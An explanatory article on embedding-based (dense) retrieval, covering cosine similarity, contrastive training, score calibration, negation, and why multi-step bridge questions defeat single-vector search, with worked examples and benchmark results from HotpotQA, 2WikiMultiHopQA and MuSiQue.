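# Why embedding-based search struggles with multi-step questions, and how far cosine similarity measures relevance

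## How does a dense retriever rank passages for a question?

Dense retrieval, also called embedding-based search, finds text by comparing lists of numbers instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns each stored passage into one such list, its embedding, and does the same with the user's query. The system then returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. AI assistants and question-answering systems use this method to pick a handful of passages from collections that can contain billions.

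A dense retriever works best when a single passage holds the answer and the question describes that passage. Many questions need several passages, including some the question doesn't describe. For example, answering "Which strait borders the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" requires passages on the building, the architect and the city, but the question names only the building. Dense retrievers often miss the other two passages. Researchers have proposed causes ranging from the limits of the vector space to how encoders learn.

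Most search systems used to match keywords, and many still do. The standard formula for this, BM25, grew out of work that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others began in the 1970s. It adds up points for each query word that a passage contains. A rare word earns more than a common one, each further repetition adds less, and a word counts for less in a long passage than in a short one. The score doesn't take into account what the words mean. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" would answer it without containing the words "bad guy". An encoder can learn to give "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors.

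Dense passage retrieval (DPR), built by Karpukhin and colleagues, is the usual reference point for the design. Dense retrieval is older than DPR, as the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes, but DPR is a particularly clear and simple example. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) still calls DPR's layout the dominant one for retrieval with a single vector per text.

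### From a question to a list of passages

For DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. A passage encoder, built on the language model BERT, turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and the search library FAISS indexed the vectors. This preparation happened once, before any search. At search time a second BERT network, the query encoder, turns the question into a vector of the same length, and the index returns the k passages whose vectors lie nearest, with k usually between 20 and 100. The index links each vector to its neighbours beforehand, so the search can follow those links towards closer vectors instead of comparing the question with all 21 million.

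Encoding the passages for DPR took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the index took another 8.5 hours on one server. A keyword index took half an hour to build. Once its index was built, DPR processed 995 questions a second, returning 100 passages for each, while BM25 processed 23.7 a second on each processor thread.

Dense retrievers encode questions and passages separately for speed. A network that reads a question and passage together can relate every word in one to every word in the other, and it usually ranks passages more accurately. But its output depends on both texts, so a system can't compute any of it before the question arrives. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that this requires one pass through the network for every passage in the collection, for every query. For DPR's Wikipedia collection, that means 21 million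 passes per question, which would take roughly as long as the 8.8 hours needed to encode the whole collection.

The search is fast because the encoder compresses each passage into a vector in advance, without knowing what will be asked. A hundred words on Copenhagen might cover its harbour, its population, its founding and the strait it lies on, and one vector has to work for questions about any of these. Shah and colleagues call this a representation bottleneck, in which the dominant themes of a text dilute its details. Cutting documents into short passages eases the problem but can separate a sentence from the context that explains it. The query also gets a single vector, which is the only thing that changes between searches because the stored vectors stay fixed.

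Newer models keep this design but change some of its parts. DPR trained separate networks for questions and passages, while Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 uses one network for both and adds a short prefix to distinguish them (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). The network produces a vector for each word or word piece, averages them, and converts the average into a vector of 768 numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3 models put a written instruction before the query and leave the passage unchanged (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). Their vectors hold 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the size of the model. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as the typical upper limit across a wide range of encoders, even though retrieval models now serve collections of billions of items.

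### Scoring by cosine

An embedding is a list of numbers, and one can also picture it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the dot product, and the division removes the effect of length. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

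In this two-dimensional example, the query vector is (0.8, 0.6). Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and the three passage vectors below also have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing and the cosine equals the dot product.

| Passage vector | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

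With k set to 2, the system returns the first two passages and drops the third. It scores each passage independently of the others, so even if the top result names a person needed to answer the rest of the question, the scores of the remaining passages do not change.

A passage vector's length affects its rank if the system doesn't divide the dot product by the vectors' lengths. Stretching (1, 0) to (2, 0) doubles its dot product with the query to 1.60, enough for first place, while its cosine stays at 0.80. DPR ranked by dot product, which did better than cosine in Karpukhin and colleagues' tests. EmbeddingGemma 2 scales every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures equal. With either measure, the ranking uses only the order of the scores and doesn't establish whether a score of 0.96 means that a passage is relevant.

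### What training makes "similar" mean

An angle between two arrows has no built-in connection with relevance. Training has to supply one, and the standard method is contrastive learning: give the encoder a question, a passage that belongs to it and several that do not, then adjust the network so that the right passage scores higher. The usual loss function, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is InfoNCE, which dates from 2018. The Persian retrieval model in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) uses it in a plain form. For a batch of B questions, each with its own passage, the loss is

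$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(q_i,p_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the labelled passage for question $q_i$. The passages of the other questions in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so the model doesn't have to encode extra ones. The exponentials turn the cosines into shares that add up to one, and the loss is small when the labelled passage's share is close to one. The temperature τ, 0.05 in this model, controls how much a small difference in cosine changes the shares.

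At that setting, the scores 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60 from the table become shares of about 96%, 4% and less than 0.1%. If the labelled passage is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.04 and training barely changes the vectors. If the labelled passage is (1, 0) instead, the loss is 3.24, and training pulls the query and (1, 0) together and pushes (0.6, 0.8) away, whatever the two passages are about.

So "similar" comes to mean "paired in the training data". Whiteley (2026) proves a version of this in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*. With many wrong answers per question, the loss approximately measures how far the model's search departs from an ideal search, which uses the notion of similarity implicit in the process that generated the pairs.

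Researchers produce training pairs in different ways. Three of DPR's five datasets came with answers but no passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the passage that BM25 ranked highest among those containing the answer. DPR therefore learned similarity partly from the keyword formula it was meant to improve on. For Qwen3, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to generate about 150 million training pairs; for retrieval, it wrote queries to fit existing documents. Both procedures match a question with a single passage and by default treat every other passage in the batch as wrong, even one that would have helped. Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by using a loss that ignores any of these other passages that score more than 0.1 above the labelled one.

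The choice of wrong passages used in training has a large effect on accuracy. Karpukhin and colleagues measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions with the answer in at least one of the first 20 passages. On development questions taken from real Google searches, using only the other passages in the batch as wrong answers gave 73.0%. Adding one passage per question that BM25 ranked high but that lacked the answer raised accuracy to 78.0%.

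On the corresponding test questions, DPR reached 78.4% and BM25 59.1%, but later re-runs of BM25 scored higher, so the real gap is smaller. On SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words, BM25 scored 68.8% and DPR 63.2%.

### Rerankers and retrieval-augmented generation

Many systems pass the top of the first list to a reranker, a slower model that takes in the query and each passage together and reorders these candidates. The Qwen3 reranker, for example, is a language model that receives both texts and has to output "yes" or "no" on whether they match; the score compares the likelihoods of the two words. Scoring 100 candidates takes 100 passes through the network, which is practical. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports that adding a reranker improves retrieval accuracy and reduces the amount of text that an AI agent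 has to process. But a reranker can only reorder what the retriever has delivered, so if the passage on Copenhagen is in 5,000th place, the reranker never receives it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes an answer from the top passages. The model can then use facts newer than its training data, and Shah and colleagues describe promising results in reducing invented statements. If the passages lack a fact the answer needs, the model has to supply it from its training or answer without it.

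### Measuring retrieval when one passage is not enough

The Opera House question is multi-step (many papers say "multi-hop"), meaning that its answer needs facts from several passages. The steps go from the building to its architect, Jørn Utzon, then from Utzon to Copenhagen, and then from Copenhagen to the Øresund. Utzon and Copenhagen are bridge entities, which link one step to the next but do not appear in the question. A benchmark that included this question would label the three passages stating these facts as gold passages, meaning the passages needed for the answer.

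DPR's accuracy measure suits such questions badly, because any one passage containing the word "Øresund" would earn a full score. A stricter measure, recall@k, is the share of a question's gold passages that appear in the first k results, averaged over all questions. Complete coverage@k, which is stricter still, is the share of questions for which the first k results include every gold passage.

Suppose the first five results are a passage on who designed the Opera House, one on Utzon's birth in Copenhagen, and three on the building's roof, its concert hall and its opening in 1973. These results include two of the three gold passages, so the question counts as two thirds in the Recall@5 average and as zero in complete coverage@5.

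Recall and complete coverage can differ widely over a whole benchmark. If a retriever finds each gold passage 80% of the time, independently of the others, recall is 0.80, but complete coverage on three-passage questions is 0.8³, or about 0.51. A language model that relies only on the retrieved passages would then have all the facts it needs for only about half of those questions.

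## What does a cosine score measure, and when does it part from relevance?

Cosine search relies on training to make the angles between vectors reflect relevance, but some training methods determine the dot products without fully determining the angles. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a type of recommender system and cautions against using cosine similarity blindly.

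### When training leaves the angles open

Steck and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a method for predicting which items a user will choose. The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The method fits two smaller matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is as close as possible to X. Each row of XA is a user's vector, and each row of B is an item's vector. The dot product of the two predicts that user's interest in that item.

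Training also penalises large values, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in the data. This is called regularisation, and Steck and colleagues compared two common forms:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right)$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first formula, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying one column of A by ten and dividing the same column of B by ten leaves that product unchanged, and therefore also the penalty and every prediction. The second formula penalises the users' and items' vectors separately, so this rescaling would change the penalty. That formula's solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change the angles between vectors.

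For example, suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we divide the second coordinate of every item by ten and multiply the second coordinate of every user by ten, the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user becomes (3, 20). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, so the items look almost identical. Rescaling also changes the items' lengths, so it can change the order in which cosine ranks items for a user.

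Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that this freedom disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, because rescaling the coordinates would change the lengths. Bouhsine overlooks some special cases in the proof. If the two items above start at length 1, rescaling can still change their cosine from 0 to 0.5 while keeping both lengths at 1. But no such rescaling is possible in a collection of many passages whose vectors point in varied directions. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 after dot-product training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary rescaling of coordinates has already affected their directions.

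The reply covers text encoders trained with a contrastive loss on cosines, like the one given earlier, so Steck and colleagues' proof doesn't make those encoders' rankings arbitrary. DPR was trained on dot products, but it also ranks by them. The warning still applies to anyone who trains a model on dot products and then searches by cosine. Steck and colleagues expected similar or larger problems in deep networks, though they tested only linear models. Bouhsine goes too far in claiming that the cosines of sentence encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships". Training on cosine ties the angles to the training pairs, which may not capture what a searcher needs.

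Cosine also discards the length of the passage vector, which can carry useful information. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained the same encoders with different scoring rules and measured nDCG@10, which gives most credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten. On multi-step questions, the BERT-based retriever Contriever scored 51.4 with cosine and 58.2 with the dot product. However, a small Qwen3 language model with no earlier retrieval training scored 49.2 with cosine and 18.7 with the dot product. Feng and Watanabe attribute this drop to the model having to learn from scratch how length relates to relevance. Whether the dot product is a reasonable alternative to cosine therefore depends on the encoder.

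### Crowded vectors and score thresholds

Many encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get a high cosine score. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would score near 0. GPT-2, a 2019 language model not trained for search, is an extreme case. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found that its embeddings of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

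Encoders trained for comparing texts also differ widely in their score ranges. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With all-mpnet-base-v2, 17.5% of the pairs passed a cosine threshold of 0.8, while 84.5% passed with gte-base. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) shows the same problem in matching sentences to story motifs. The cutoff halfway between the average score for matches and the average for non-matches was 0.77 with one encoder and 0.25 with another.

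A narrow score range doesn't necessarily harm the ranking, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. In Tacheny's test, e5-base scored 82.6% of the pairs above 0.8, yet its ranking of the pairs was the closest of the six encoders' to the human ranking. Tacheny corrects the scores by fitting an increasing function for each encoder that maps its cosines to human ratings. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated 0.8 or higher ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders before the correction, and from 79% to 86% after it. The correction makes thresholds more useful, but it can't bring a missed passage into the top results, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores.

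The ranking suffers when a few directions dominate the vectors. Cosine multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, so one coordinate with very large values can determine most of the score. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. One of them was a rank-based measure, which compares only the order of the coordinates within each vector, so a very large coordinate counts only as the largest. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the datasets' labels, where 1 means the same order. On the ten encoders with well-spread vectors, the best alternative's correlation was 0.001 higher than cosine's. On the other nine, it was 0.055 higher, and the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053.

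To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten most dominant directions from the vectors of those nine encoders. Cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. Most of the nine were language models not trained to compare texts, but one of them, E5-Mistral, had been trained with a cosine objective. None of the datasets tested search. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that replacing cosine would improve a typical retrieval encoder, since nearly all the retrieval encoders in the study had well-spread vectors.

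### Why scores from different queries don't compare

Even with a single encoder, a score of 0.7 can indicate different degrees of relevance for different questions. The contrastive loss described earlier compares the passages' scores for one question at a time. Lowering all three cosines in the earlier example by 0.4, to 0.56, 0.40 and 0.20, would leave the passages' shares unchanged, because the shares depend only on the differences between the scores. Training therefore doesn't directly push scores for different questions onto a common scale. A passage scoring 0.56 for one question may answer it, while a passage scoring 0.80 for another may be useless.

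*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) uses the term "cross-query calibration" for scores that share a scale across queries, and notes that the usual retrieval measures don't test for it. Recall@k, for example, depends only on the order of passages within each question. So an encoder can do well on a benchmark even if its scores are a poor guide to whether a search has succeeded. Without this calibration, merging the results of several searches by raw score is also risky, since one query's scores may all be higher than another's.

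One alternative is to look at how the scores spread within one result list, since a successful search should separate the relevant passages from the rest. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) evaluates several such measures, including the difference between the first and the k-th score, on searches that require reasoning. But if a multi-step question asks where a building's architect was born, a passage about the building could stand out clearly while the passage on the architect's birthplace is missing from the list.

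### Word frequency and a proposed replacement for cosine

An earlier paper, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022), found that cosine underestimates the similarity between uses of common words. It compared BERT's vectors for the same word in pairs of sentences. For the most frequent tenth of the words, people judged that 54% of the pairs used the word in the same sense, while a cosine threshold tuned on other examples put the figure at 25%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that BERT spreads a frequent word's vectors over a larger region, which widens the angles between uses with the same meaning. They studied single words in a model not trained for search, so their results don't show that current encoders underrate passages with common words.

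*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes replacing cosine with a score called recos. When the dot product is positive, recos divides it by the dot product of the same two vectors after sorting each one's coordinates from smallest to largest. The score is 1 whenever both vectors rank their coordinates in the same order, even if they point in different directions. This can change which passage ranks first. In the earlier example with the query (0.8, 0.6), the passage (0.6, 0.8) had a cosine of 0.96 and ranked ahead of (1, 0), which had 0.80. With recos, (0.6, 0.8) still scores 0.96, but (1, 0) scores 0.80/0.80 = 1 and ranks first.

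Ai tested recos with 11 models on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Recos beat cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations, but the average correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, rose only from 65.83 to 66.12. The cosine baselines are surprisingly weak. On the STS Benchmark, one of the seven sets, cosine scored 65.6 with Ai's BGE model, whereas Tacheny measured 85.9 with bge-base. Different versions or settings may explain the gap, but BGE's average gain of 0.08 from recos means little next to a difference of 20 points. Ai notes that sorting the coordinates adds computation, which can matter in searches over billions of vectors. Ai didn't test retrieval, so there is no evidence yet that recos finds more of the passages a question needs.

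### On topic but no use for the answer

A passage can closely resemble a question and still not help answer it. For the question "Where was Arve Furset born?", a passage on another musician's birthplace gives the right kind of fact about the wrong person. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the datasets used to train encoders mostly reward shared words, paraphrase and shared topic. In their pilot study, leading encoders only slightly outperformed a simple word-based baseline on tests of implied meaning, such as a speaker's attitude. Although factual questions rarely depend on a speaker's attitude, they often depend on a detail, such as a name, that changes the answer without changing the topic.

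In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database. For each of 24 relations, such as place of birth, they rewrote up to 1,000 facts as questions with a fixed wording. DPR, trained on real Google questions, did much worse than BM25. The table shows how often the first 20 passages contained the answer; [E] stands for the name of a person or place.

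| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Average over all 24 relations | 49.7% | 72.0% |

DPR did well on the most common names and much worse on rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was. BM25 gives a rare name extra weight, but DPR encodes it with the rest of the passage in a single vector. Sciavolino and colleagues found that DPR placed the passages answering birthplace questions close together, which made it hard to pick out the one about the right person.

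More training on birthplace questions raised DPR's accuracy on them from 25.4% to 73.9%, even though the training and test facts had no words in common. Updating only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, and updating only the query encoder gave 45.4%, so most of the improvement came from moving the passage embeddings apart. The extra training also lowered accuracy on the Google questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

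These results matter for multi-step search because its later steps are often questions of this kind, such as where Jørn Utzon was born. The original question is even less help in finding the answer because it doesn't name Utzon.

DPR dates from 2020, and current encoders do better overall. *RARE* (2026) reports that dense retrievers, including Qwen3 models, beat BM25, though by less in financial, legal and patent collections, whose passages overlap more in content. BM25 can still do better on queries with rare words. In the code-search study *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), one query contained the unusual function name "simplify_regexp". BM25 scored 1.00 on it and the dense retriever 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On a query with more common words, BM25 scored 0.00 and the dense retriever 1.00. With BM25 set to its best passage length, no encoder kept a statistically significant lead in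 either of the study's two collections of queries. These queries concern code, so they don't show how far current encoders have closed the gap on rare personal names.

### Negation and exclusion

A single "not" can reverse a query's meaning without changing its topic. The NevIR benchmark (2024) measures whether this affects the ranking. Each test has two documents and two queries that differ by a negation, with one right document for each query. A retriever passes a test only if it ranks the right document higher for both queries (*NSFL*, 2026). Random guessing would pass a quarter of the tests, and a retriever that ignored the negation would pass none, because it would rank the same document first both times.

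*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that after training on NevIR's own data, dense retrievers passed about 50% of the tests and rerankers passed about 75%. So reading the query and document together, as rerankers do, helps, but targeted training didn't solve the problem for either type of model.

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer encoders on documents. They used a language model to reverse one claim in each document and leave the rest intact, producing about 63,000 pairs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56% of the pairs it retrieved, a Jina encoder in 52% and BM25 in 69%. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. But the queries name a topic without saying which version of the claim is wanted, so ranking the original higher isn't clearly right. BM25 may also have favored the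 original only because the edit removed words that matched the query. The size of the gap between the two scores is more informative, and for both dense retrievers it was typically about 0.01.

Results in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) suggest that some encoders capture negation, but that shared wording often outweighs it in the cosine score. Reversing a sentence usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase replaces most of them, so many tests that compare the two also compare different amounts of shared wording. One encoder gave a cosine of 0.96 to a pair of instructions that differed in whether to withhold or administer a study drug. In 13 of 18 comparisons built the usual way, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest encoders ranked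 the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The study had only ten pairs per condition.

Shared wording is a particular problem for search when the query names something the user doesn't want. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested two OpenAI and two Qwen3 encoders on 3,452 such queries, including one that asked for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The encoders placed the right document in the top five for about 94% of the queries, but they also placed the excluded document there for 73% to 89%.

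Kim and colleagues then had a language model extract the unwanted part of each query, and lowered each document's score by 0.3 times its similarity to that part. With OpenAI's larger encoder, the excluded document reached the top five for 54% of queries, down from 89%, while the right document stayed at about 94%. The passage vectors hadn't changed, so part of the failure came from how a single query vector combines what the user wants and doesn't want. The penalty sometimes pushed down a correct document that mentioned the excluded name only in passing.

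## Why does the vector of a multi-step question miss the facts needed later?

Even an encoder that handled rare names and negation perfectly could fail on multi-step questions, because the question often leaves out a name that the search needs. Suppose an engineering firm's private archive holds the answer to "Where was the engineer who approved the Harlow bridge born?" One passage states that Mara Quint approved the bridge, and another that Quint was born in Leeds. This is a better test case than the Sydney Opera House, because a model may have learned about Jørn Utzon in training.

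### The missing name

Suppose each embedding has three coordinates, which stand for bridges, births and Mara Quint. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates without such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. The multi-step question is about a bridge and a birth and doesn't mention Quint, so its vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The question "Where was Mara Quint born?" has the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). As before, all the vectors have length 1.

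| Passage | Vector | Score for the original question | Score for "Where was Mara Quint born?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Quint approved the Harlow bridge | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| B: Quint was born in Leeds | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| C: another bridge engineer's birth | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |

For the original question, the useless passage C ranks first and passage B, which contains the answer, ranks last. B shares only the topic of birth with the question. Its largest coordinate, 0.8 for Quint, adds nothing to the score because the question's vector has a zero there. When someone reads passage A and then searches for Quint by name, B scores 1.00, even though the passage vectors are the same.

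A real archive could contain many passages like C. If it has similar birth passages for 500 bridge engineers, nothing in the question would make the encoder rank Quint's above the others, and a list of five would include hers about 1% of the time. If the archive covers only three engineers, all three passages fit into the list, and the search succeeds without identifying the right engineer. The same encoder can therefore look much better on a small collection than on a large one.

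A longer vector wouldn't solve this. Suppose the archive also has a passage stating that Lena Orr was born in York, and a second firm's archive is identical except that passage A names Orr as the engineer who approved the bridge. The question and the two birth passages are worded the same for both firms, so an encoder gives them the same vectors and the same scores. If Quint's passage ranks above Orr's, the order is right for the first firm but wrong for the second. This is true for any vector size, unless the encoder has learned from one of the archives who approved the bridge. A reranker that reads the question with one birth passage at a time has the same problem, because neither text links the bridge to a name.

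*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a MuSiQue question that asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed a band. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, whose band, Broken Social Scene, formed in Toronto. Greyhound buses there leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A search with the question alone returns passages about greyhound dogs, a Greyhound coach model and a person named Darling. Each matches a word in the question, but answering the question requires passages about Drew and Toronto.

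### Bridge questions and comparison questions

Some multi-step questions name everything the search needs. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes bridge questions from comparison questions. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" is a bridge question, because the search has to identify Thom Yorke first. The comparison question "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" needs two passages, but it names both players, so a single search may find both passages.

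A reader could also use the archive to answer a comparison question, such as "Were Mara Quint and Lena Orr born in the same city?" If the three coordinates represent births, Quint and Orr, the question's vector is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.57). Quint's birth passage, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and Orr's, (0.6, 0, 0.8), both score about 0.81. A passage about anyone else's birth scores 0.36 because it matches only the topic.

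Yang and colleagues' results show how much the missing name matters. They first gave a question-answering model ten paragraphs, including the two needed for the answer. In a harder test, a keyword search picked the ten from the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 43% to 20% on bridge questions, but only from 49% to 44% on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to comparison questions usually containing both names. Because this search used no embeddings, the trouble with bridge questions isn't limited to embedding-based search.

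A smaller, more recent test gave a similar result. In *StratRAG* (Patodiya, 2026), each HotpotQA question came with a pool of 15 passages, two of them gold. A combination of BM25 and MiniLM, a small encoder, reached a Recall@2 of 0.67 on 171 bridge questions and 0.88 on comparison questions. There were only 17 comparison questions, so the 0.88 represents 30 of 34 gold passages and would change noticeably with a few different results. Patodiya suggests that comparison questions are easier because words such as "older" also appear in the titles of the gold passages. The names in the questions are a likelier reason, since Wikipedia titles usually name the subject of the article and seldom contain words like "older".

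*Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing the question with the first gold passage as queries for finding the second gold passage. It measured AUC, the probability that the right passage outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. For comparison questions in the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, the question's AUC was 0.65 higher than the first passage's. For questions that describe the second entity without naming it, the question's AUC was 0.11 to 0.12 lower, even though the encoders had been trained with questions, not whole passages, as queries.

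Bacellar then removed the sentence in the first passage that named the next entity and its relation to the first entity. Results fell by 8.6 to 14.1 points. That sentence alone worked about as well as the whole passage. In the Harlow example, it corresponds to "Quint approved the Harlow bridge".

### How the benchmarks build their questions

Most of the evidence on multi-step retrieval comes from three benchmarks based on Wikipedia, which differ in how strictly each step depends on the one before.

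For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues paired articles when the opening paragraph of one linked to the other. Crowd workers read both paragraphs and wrote a question that should require both. For comparison questions, the workers saw two entries from the same list, such as a list of the highest mountains. Yang and colleagues classified 100 of the resulting 112,779 questions, drawn from the development and test sets, and found that 42 required identifying a bridge entity before the next step. Another 27 were comparisons, 15 asked for something that fits several descriptions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", and six needed only one paragraph.

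In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates. They drew the facts from Wikidata, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object. One fact links *La La Land* to its distributor, Summit Entertainment, and another links that company to a founder, Bernd Eichinger. Together these facts give the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The paragraph on the film has to mention the company but not the answer.

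About 45% of the questions have this form, and 30% are plain comparisons. Another 21% combine the two, such as a question asking which of two films has the director who was born first. That question names the films but not the directors, so a search has to find two bridge entities. In the remaining 4%, a single word implies an extra step. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" doesn't mention Lincoln's mother, but answering it from the stored facts requires finding her first.

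*MuSiQue* has the strictest design. Trivedi and colleagues (2021) started from single-step questions in five existing datasets and joined two when the answer to one appeared in the other. They removed that answer from the later question, then gave the question to trained models with the gold paragraph and nine others. If the models could still answer, the later question didn't depend on the earlier one and was discarded. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed this filter. Trivedi and colleagues also discarded opening questions that the models could answer without any paragraphs, which removed facts the models could recall or guess.

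Crowd workers turned the surviving chains into 24,814 questions of two to four steps. One asks for the currency used where Billy Giles died. Answering it requires finding that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Other questions have two starting points, such as one that names both Malakoff and Philipsburg. The number of steps therefore doesn't always indicate how many of the needed passages are about something the question doesn't name.

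### HotpotQA's shortcuts

Models can often answer HotpotQA questions without following the intended steps. One question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first step is to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but only one of the paragraphs supplied with the question describes a person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without that step.

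Such shortcuts are common. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reasoned in a single step. Its F1 score on HotpotQA, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, was 67, about as good as the best multi-step models of the time. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. Trivedi and colleagues ran a similar test on all three benchmarks with a model that could read only one paragraph per question. It scored 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue.

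A shortcut that helps a model reading ten paragraphs may not help a search through millions, since Wikipedia describes many satirical novelists. But the wording of HotpotQA questions often helps the search too. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (Samadi and Rafiei, 2023) counted how often the questions shared a rare word with their two gold passages. About 77% shared one with each, which gave a keyword search some way to reach both passages from the question. Only about 20% followed the pattern of the Harlow question, where one rare word links the question to one passage and another links that passage to the next. These percentages depend on which words count as rare, and sharing a rare word with the question doesn't guarantee that a passage will rank high.

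The shared words seem to help dense retrieval as well. Bacellar took bridge-type questions whose first gold passage was already in the top five and checked whether searching with the question alone also placed the second one there. With the encoder BGE-large, it did for 85.6% of the HotpotQA questions and 64.4% of the MuSiQue questions. Testing only on HotpotQA can therefore overstate how well one-shot search handles questions whose steps really depend on each other.

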